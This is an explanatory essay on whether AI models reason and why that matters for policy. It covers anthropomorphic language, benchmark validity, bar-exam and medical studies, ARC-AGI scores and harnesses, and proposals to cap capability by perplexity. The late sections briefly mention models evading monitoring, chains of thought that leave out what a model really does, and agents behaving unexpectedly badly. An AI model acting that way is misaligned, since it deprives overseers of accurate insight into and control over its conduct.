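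People who object to describing AI in human-like language usually assume that it changes what readers believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States. Most read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each article had two versions. One said, for instance, that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

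The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Fixed opinions don't explain this, because a separate group of 97 people did change their minds in one sitting. After reading articles about the dangers of AI, they had a clearly worse opinion of its effect on society and less faith in safety tests.

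However, the researchers never asked participants whether AI thinks or understands, and words like "think" seem most likely to affect those beliefs. Participants had also probably read human-like descriptions of AI for years, so one more article might not add much. Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure could still matter. The result gives us reason to doubt that a single headline distorts public opinion, but it doesn't show that describing AI in human terms is harmless.

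Some metaphors imply more than others. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as the rise and fall of "secret AI civilizations". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading", though he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. The word "civilization" implies much more than saying that a program "thinks" a file is missing, because it suggests a shared culture and history that a reader could easily take as part of what happened.

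### The Associated Press reminder

On 23 September 2026, the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many journalists follow, posted on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told writers to avoid language that "gives them human characteristics". *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected some of the angry replies.

According to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the AP's first guidance on AI already warned against attributing human characteristics or gendered pronouns to these systems, and reminded journalists that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. The language writer Mignon Fogarty says in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules* that the rule exists because the output sounds so human that people misunderstand how the systems work.

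Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, objected to a style book making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". His objection seems right about the first part of the post. Whether models think depends on the standard we apply, and the AP may well be correct by Boghossian's standard but probably isn't by Buckner's. But an editor could give the advice about wording without claiming to know whether models think.

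Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AI systems clearly think and understand, and that a definition must be wrong if it excludes something able to solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics). This goes too far in the other direction, because by the same argument EQP would have understood algebra. Ball's case would be stronger if he also relied on what happens inside the models.

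The philosopher Henry Shevlin, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. In his view, we often use "mentalistic language without literal commitment". People say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, and nobody takes them literally. But the surveys suggest that many readers aren't sure whether to take such language literally when it describes a chatbot, so a writer can't always rely on them to treat it as a figure of speech.

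### When avoiding "thinks" misleads

Bender and Inie recommend assigning agency to the people who use a system rather than the system itself, and they admit that the results can be longer and a bit clunky. The extra length is worth it if the description is clearer, but sometimes the description is less accurate. "Anthropic's researchers used software to find an algorithm for 3-SAT" is literally true, but most readers would assume that the researchers had worked out the main idea, when a model found it with no human input. Similarly, someone who reads that a program "generated text resembling a proof" of the Riemann hypothesis will probably conclude that the proof is invalid.

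The AP's 2026 stylebook has a new entry on AI agents, which Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, summarises as covering systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. The entry also advises writers to explain what the agent does in the particular case. That advice works for most of the disputed verbs, such as "thinks". "The model thinks the patient has pneumonia" could suggest a doctor's considered opinion. A writer could instead say "the model's first suggestion was pneumonia, and its first suggestion is right in about seven cases out of ten", which shows readers how far to trust the suggestion without having to settle whether the model thinks.

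## What can a test score establish about ability?

Saying that a model is "right in about seven cases out of ten" is more informative than saying that it "thinks", but only if the test cases resemble the ones the reader has in mind. A model could get that score on tidy written cases and do much worse with real patients. It could also score far below its ability because the test was badly set up.

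### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems. A child who reads slowly will do badly even if she can add well, so the test partly measures reading. Comparing scores across tests can reveal this. Scores on a valid arithmetic test should rise and fall with scores on other arithmetic tests (convergent validity) and much less with scores on reading tests (discriminant validity).

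With language models, some errors push the score up and others push it down. Suppose a model can solve a share a of questions it has never seen, has memorised the answers to a share m of the test, and loses a share f of its right answers because they are in the wrong format. Then

score = (1 − f) × [m + (1 − m) × a]

If a is 60 per cent, m is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the score is 61 per cent. It is within about one point of a only because the two errors nearly cancel. The score would rise to 68 per cent if the testers fixed only the format, and fall to 54 per cent if they replaced only the memorised questions.

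Another problem with exams for people is that they leave out whatever examiners can take for granted. Someone who has learned enough law to pass a bar exam can nearly always follow a client's story and knows not to make up a court case. Bar exams don't check whether candidates invent cases, because people hardly ever do. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. A person's exam score is good evidence of many untested abilities that usually come with the tested ones, but Vafa and colleagues found that abilities often don't go together in the same way in models.

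### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully researchers design benchmarks for language models. The team searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 18 per cent of these benchmarks were about reasoning.

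Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though many benchmarks are small enough for chance to affect scores substantially. The standard error of a score p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a model that gets 80 per cent on 100 questions could easily have a true accuracy between 72 and 88 per cent. With 2,500 questions, the range narrows to about 78 to 82 per cent. A four-point lead is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models on a 100-question test, but much stronger evidence on a 2,500-question test.

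Over a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, the school competition that Golikov and colleagues scrambled. Students take it without calculators, so it uses numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger ones. They consider GSM8K, the set of school word problems behind GSM-Symbolic, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. The problem arises when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

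These counts describe only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

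A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile was based on a February sitting in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and these repeat takers score much lower than other candidates. Martínez also calculated GPT-4's percentile in other groups of candidates.

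| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| Candidates at a recent July sitting | about 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed (estimate) | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. Those researchers reject the conclusion that the percentile was overstated, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

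The reanalysis seems right about the comparison group, since few people would call a candidate outstanding for beating others who had mostly failed before. But GPT-4 still passed, and ranking near the middle of newly qualified lawyers was remarkable for a model in 2023. The essays are probably the more informative part, because writing an argument is closer to a lawyer's work than choosing among four answers, and GPT-4 did much worse on them. Neither side's percentile shows how well the model would have advised a client. (Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the episode is now mainly of historical interest.)

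### Two medical studies

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a more realistic test than a medical exam, which usually gives all the relevant facts at once. In the simulation, a doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient and must decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that propose and debate diagnoses like a panel of doctors.

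On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36 per cent of the time when they could use reference materials and 22 per cent when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and doctors 47 per cent. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

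That is a large difference, but the doctors worked alone, and hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from the panel. Medical journals also print cases because they are unusual and have a definite answer, so they can't be used to measure how often a system would send someone with an ordinary headache for needless tests. The emergency cases are more useful for that reason.

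*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what happens when members of the public consult a model themselves. The researchers gave 1,298 people written scenarios about a patient with symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice.

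Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than people who used other sources. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them.

The models usually mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but people often left out important symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

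The two studies are compatible, because one measured a system that asked its own questions and the other measured people and models together. The public trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But the trial also found that simulated patients didn't predict the difficulties real people had, which is a reason for caution about Microsoft's figures, since its patients were simulated too. Those figures are good evidence that the system can diagnose hard cases when it gets clear answers to its questions, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a worried person typed in their symptoms at home.

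### ARC-AGI from 2024 to 2026

The two medical studies tested different models on different tasks, whereas the ARC-AGI series consists of one organisation's attempts, over time, to measure the same ability. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, co-founded that organisation, ARC Prize, to run the tests. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

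GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on the original puzzles in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". But in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and announced a harder version of the test.

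*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of that version, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle. The organisers also noticed a new form of contamination. Their prompts gave the grids as digits and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning. It had evidently learned a lot about this type of puzzle, even if it had never seen the ones in the test.

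A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and the winner got 91.25 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. So success on these puzzles doesn't require anything like the broad knowledge of a large language model, and a high score is poor evidence of it.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so taking more actions to finish a game earns less. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public ones.

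At first the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The organisers reviewed 160 replays and found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was playing more efficiently than most people.

| Date | Test | System | Score | What ARC Prize concluded |
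|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% (87.5% with more computing) | A new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but not AGI |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24.03% | Repeatedly refining a solution works, but AGI needs new ideas |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Models grasp single actions but misunderstand the game |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (99.9% with OpenAI's settings) | A major milestone, but not AGI |
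| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 91.25% | The format has served its purpose |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (100% with OpenAI's settings) | The next test should require new ideas |

A test that people find easy and models fail is good evidence that the models lack some ability. If models later pass it, we know only that they have gained that ability or found a way to pass without it. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, so it is a little unfair to say that it keeps changing its standard as models improve.

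But ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, with OpenAI's settings, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Astra also kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand it invented for each game. Blind trial and error would take far more actions, so the low action count is strong evidence that Astra worked out general rules for games it hadn't seen. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations don't.

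### When the set-up hides an ability

Astra's two scores in September, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from the same model playing the same games. The difference was in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI had found a problem with the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part.

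OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a similar effect.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet argued against special set-ups, The Decoder reported. Ordinary people can solve the games without one, he said, so a system with general intelligence should be able to as well. This is a good argument against a set-up that contains hints about the games, but a weaker one against letting a model keep its earlier reasoning, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report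 them and their cost.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems the best solution. The standard score measures how well a model performs with only the notes it has selected to keep, which varies between models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent this way and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3, but Astra scored 100 per cent with OpenAI's settings. A single ranking would have left out one of these results.

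People's scores depend on the set-up too. The doctors in Microsoft's study went from 22 to 36 per cent when they could look things up, but the reference books hadn't made them better at reasoning. The same issue came up when Lawsen let models write a program for the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing every move. Whether a tool helps show an ability or replaces it depends on what the testers want to measure. Astra also played ARC-AGI-3 with the ability to run code, and wrote its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human players had no such tools.

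### Better tests and their limits

The simplest remedy for memorisation is to use fresh questions. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and generating new ones regularly. This stops a model from recalling the answers, but the model can still be familiar with the type of question, as Gemini 3 was with ARC's colours. Developers also tend to improve whatever a popular benchmark measures, even if they never see its secret questions. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, as may have happened with GSM-Symbolic.

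Testing each rule with many variants, as Mondorf and colleagues did with ten grids per puzzle, makes a model much less likely to pass by guessing. But with a strict pass mark, a model can fail because of occasional slips, and variants generated by the same program may all allow the same shortcut. Bean and colleagues suggest testing incidental skills separately, such as following the answer format, and letting a model try again if its answer is in the wrong format. This would help distinguish formatting errors from failures to find the rule.

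Evaluators can also score the rule a model states as well as its answer, as Beger and colleagues did with ConceptARC. But sorting rules by hand takes a lot of work, and the stated rule may not be the one the model used. The method therefore works best when the model is also tested on new cases where the stated rule and other plausible rules give different answers.

None of these remedies shows how useful a model will be in practice. That requires a trial in real use. The trial with the public found a problem that did not show up in the models' own scores. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply only to the combination of model, user and task tested. If people do badly, the cause may be the model, the way it presents its suggestions or what users choose to tell it. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Hospitals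 will probably have much better models available by the time it finishes, so its findings about how doctors and patients work with the system may stay useful longer than its accuracy figures.

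## How does the confusion affect policy?

A hospital considering a system like Microsoft's needs to know how often the system is right about real patients. Whether it reasons matters only if the answer helps predict its mistakes. Government decisions about AI depend on several different questions, though people often argue as if they all depended on whether models really reason. A rule about cyberattacks depends mainly on what a model can produce. Handing official decisions to a model is sensible only if it stays reliable in new situations. How we should treat AI systems themselves probably depends on whether they can feel anything.

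Nobody seems to have documented a law that came out differently because lawmakers confused fluent output with reasoning. It is easier to show that a single yes-or-no verdict on whether models reason would be a poor guide to policy decisions.

### Old attacks, only faster

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

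AI agents can do a lot of damage through speed alone, even if they use only familiar techniques. Suppose a well-known attack works on one company in 500. A criminal who needs a day for each attempt will succeed about once every 16 months, while one whose agents try 1,000 companies a day will succeed about twice a day.

A government that believes models can't reason might wrongly conclude that they are of little use to attackers. The opposite belief might lead it to spend money defending against ingenious new attacks, when ordinary precautions would stop nearly all the real ones.

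Developers also use results to judge whether a model helps people with weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model. The testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. If the rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the danger is the same whether the model worked out its advice or repeated it from a textbook.

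How a model works has some relevance to policy. A model that could only repeat published methods would be no help with a weapon that nobody had described, so how well a model generalises affects which dangers to expect next. But testers can study this by giving the model new tasks, without deciding what to call the process.

### Handing over decisions

Suppose a council wants a model to decide applications for housing support. The model agrees with experienced officers on 98 per cent of 10,000 past cases. Then a large factory closes, and many people with unusual work histories apply. The model may have learned the rules for eligibility, or that successful applications usually included a letter from a particular charity. Either would fit the old cases, but only the rules would work for the new ones. Vafa and colleagues' taxi models had a similar problem when a few streets closed.

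The council can't test the model on every future case, so evidence about how the model reaches its decisions is valuable. To gather it, the council could change the charity's name in some applications or look for the relevant circuits in the model. But concluding that the model "reasons" would be too vague, because a model can reason from the wrong rule, as some did with coloured grids, or apply the right rule and make a mistake partway through.

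Showing that a language model doesn't reason would not settle whether a government should use it. Governments already use ordinary software to calculate pensions, and few people would say that it reasons. They can rely on it because they know what rules it follows and where those rules apply. A language model is harder to predict, which is a good argument for caution whether or not it reasons.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including the system's role in the decision. A model's chain of thought may leave out what actually decided the case, so it can't be relied on as that explanation. The Act will also require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can guard against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Steyvers and colleagues found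 that people trust longer explanations more, which suggests that this concern is justified.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake how others treat it. On many accounts, this depends on whether it can feel pleasure or pain. A newborn baby can't follow a syllogism, but it is wrong to hurt one. The theorem prover EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, but people don't think it was cruel to switch it off. Anyone who argues that a model deserves protection because it can reason, or that its treatment can't matter because it can't reason, still has to show how reasoning bears on moral status.

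Some philosophers think that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could have moral status without any feelings. On that view, evidence about reasoning is relevant but not enough, because the system would also need something like aims of its own.

Legal status is also a separate question from whether something can think or feel. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain. In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids the state to grant legal personhood to artificial intelligence. The law also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather, so it evidently isn't based on a theory about how language models think.

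### What official documents measure

Official definitions of AI capability also mostly leave out reasoning. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter duties apply if it poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

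Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over the threshold but hardly more capable. The European Commission can also consider other factors, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many users it has.

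Legislators use the word "reasoning" in the Act's preamble, where they explain that AI systems go beyond basic data processing because their capacity to infer enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". But the same passage includes systems that draw conclusions from knowledge and rules that people have written down, so the standard is much lower than Boghossian's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes capability mainly by what systems can do, such as mathematics, programming and working autonomously. Bengio and colleagues call this ability "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. They also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Policymakers who rely on these tests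 therefore face the problem of construct validity.

Regulators can therefore manage without a theory of reasoning, but they still need something they can measure. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure taken directly from next-token prediction.

### A limit based on predicting text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't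 fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

As a shared measure, they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

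perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, here ln 4, or about 1.39.

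*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. The proposed measure is log-perplexity, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). The scores can't be perplexities themselves, because perplexity is never below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the latest models.

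### What perplexity says about reasoning

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because prediction and compression are equivalent. Someone who predicts a text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens. A token with a probability of 1/4 needs two bits, and one with 1/8 needs three.

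There is good evidence that this measure tracks general ability. Across models from different developers, researchers have found a correlation of about −0.95 between average benchmark scores and the number of bits a model needs to compress text. It would be strange to ignore such a measure just because it is about prediction.

But an average over all tokens is a poor measure of any particular ability, and the most common strings contribute most of it. In the invented example from earlier, the ability to make a rare kind of deduction reduced the loss by only 0.00023 per token. The whole fall in OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5 is about 800 times as large. A model could therefore learn to make such deductions with hardly any change in its perplexity, or improve its perplexity a lot without learning to make them.

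A score also doesn't show in advance what a model will be able to do. Thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the gap between perplexity and tests that people can act on as one of four challenges for his own proposal.

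According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". That comparison is a little misleading, because an IQ test scores people's answers to problems, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts text someone else wrote. Perplexity is also measured before the reinforcement learning that makes reasoning models much better at solving problems.

### Kaplan's reply

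Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

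The most important problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some figures from a reply to the proposal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

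Thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, which implies that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A minimum permitted loss set slightly below GPT-4's would probably have allowed all of that progress. Loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would be more restrictive now.

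Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. One such token in a text makes the probability of the whole text zero and the perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for plausible reasons.

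Even honest companies could get scores that aren't comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another model gave it the same probability but read it as two tokens instead of three, its perplexity would be the square root of 64, or 8, instead of 4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

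The third drawback is that limiting the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

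Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using on larger models. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, progress could catch up very quickly. They also think that today's models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would help and the companies could improve the standard later. That seems reasonable if the alternative is no limit, but a weak limit could also make people less willing to agree on a better one, a risk that Larsen and colleagues think the benefits probably outweigh.

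Kaplan would also track a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. None of these requires deciding whether the model reasons, but the ability to evade monitoring does raise the question of how models get their answers. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki wants better tools than today's monitors, which read the chain of thought and are less useful when it leaves out what the model is really doing, as it sometimes does.

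### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and other scholars advised governments on companies' claims in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands. A working group spent eight months writing it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Much of it covers mathematicians' own practices, such as giving credit and checking proofs.

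In one recommendation to policymakers, headed "Don't believe the hype", the working group warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advises consulting experts, including mathematicians, rather than relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results.

The working group also objects to publicity that treats specific mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's "general reasoning capacities". It notes that companies often train models on proofs because they believe skill at proving theorems will carry over to general reasoning. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, said in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that companies like to suggest that a model which can solve mathematical problems can solve everything, and that this creates "misplaced confidence".

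The declaration is about companies' products in general, but news reports narrowed its warning to mathematics. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) described it as a warning about AI systems' mathematical abilities, and Futurism presented it as one about their capacity to solve complex mathematical problems. Someone can accept that a model has proved a difficult theorem and still doubt that it would make a good lawyer, but a reader of these reports might have concluded that such proofs were in doubt.

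The timing may have encouraged this reading, because OpenAI had announced its result on Erdős's unit distance problem shortly before the declaration. siliconreckoner observes in *“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics* that nearly every article about the declaration mentioned that result, and most began with it. Readers probably took the declaration for a reply to OpenAI, though the two were independent. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), one of the declaration's authors complains instead that the media uncritically repeat companies' publicity and so distort the purposes of mathematics.

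### How the warning has held up

"Don't believe the hype" turned out to be a poor warning about mathematical ability. In early August, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned Ramsey numbers. Among any six people, three all know each other or three are all strangers. In the general version, we colour the link between each pair of points with one of k colours and ask how many points guarantee a triangle of a single colour. The AI proved that this number grows faster than exponentially with k. Gowers wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime, and called the ten results "extraordinarily impressive".

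Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden conference but did not sign the declaration. In July he explained in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that concrete disagreement was not his main reason. He praised the August results but also thought that models were not yet better than all people at every part of mathematics, so his praise doesn't contradict the declaration's text. By September Tao and the other Fields medallists had accepted that models could solve major open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

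The objection to treating mathematics as a measure of general reasoning has held up better. Models that could solve famous problems still failed to invent a competitive training method in Epoch AI's test, and none of the six models Hong tested met the standard expected of an employee. But GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, though models can be good at other things too.

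Consulting experts is sensible, though even they can be wrong about what models will do next, as Tao was about the Riemann hypothesis. Companies' announcements have a mixed record too. The 2025 claim about GPT-5 and Erdős's problems was wrong, while the much bigger claims of autumn 2026 were right. Policymakers could have asked whether outsiders had checked the results, since they could not have told which claims were right from how impressive they sounded or who made them.

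Most claims about AI are harder to check than a proof. No program can certify that a model will treat housing applicants fairly or that it won't help someone attack a hospital, so governments need independent tests and trials to assess such claims. The declaration also calls for regulation of AI because of its use in war and mass surveillance, its role in spreading misinformation and the environmental harm it causes. These concerns would apply even if models did not reason at all.
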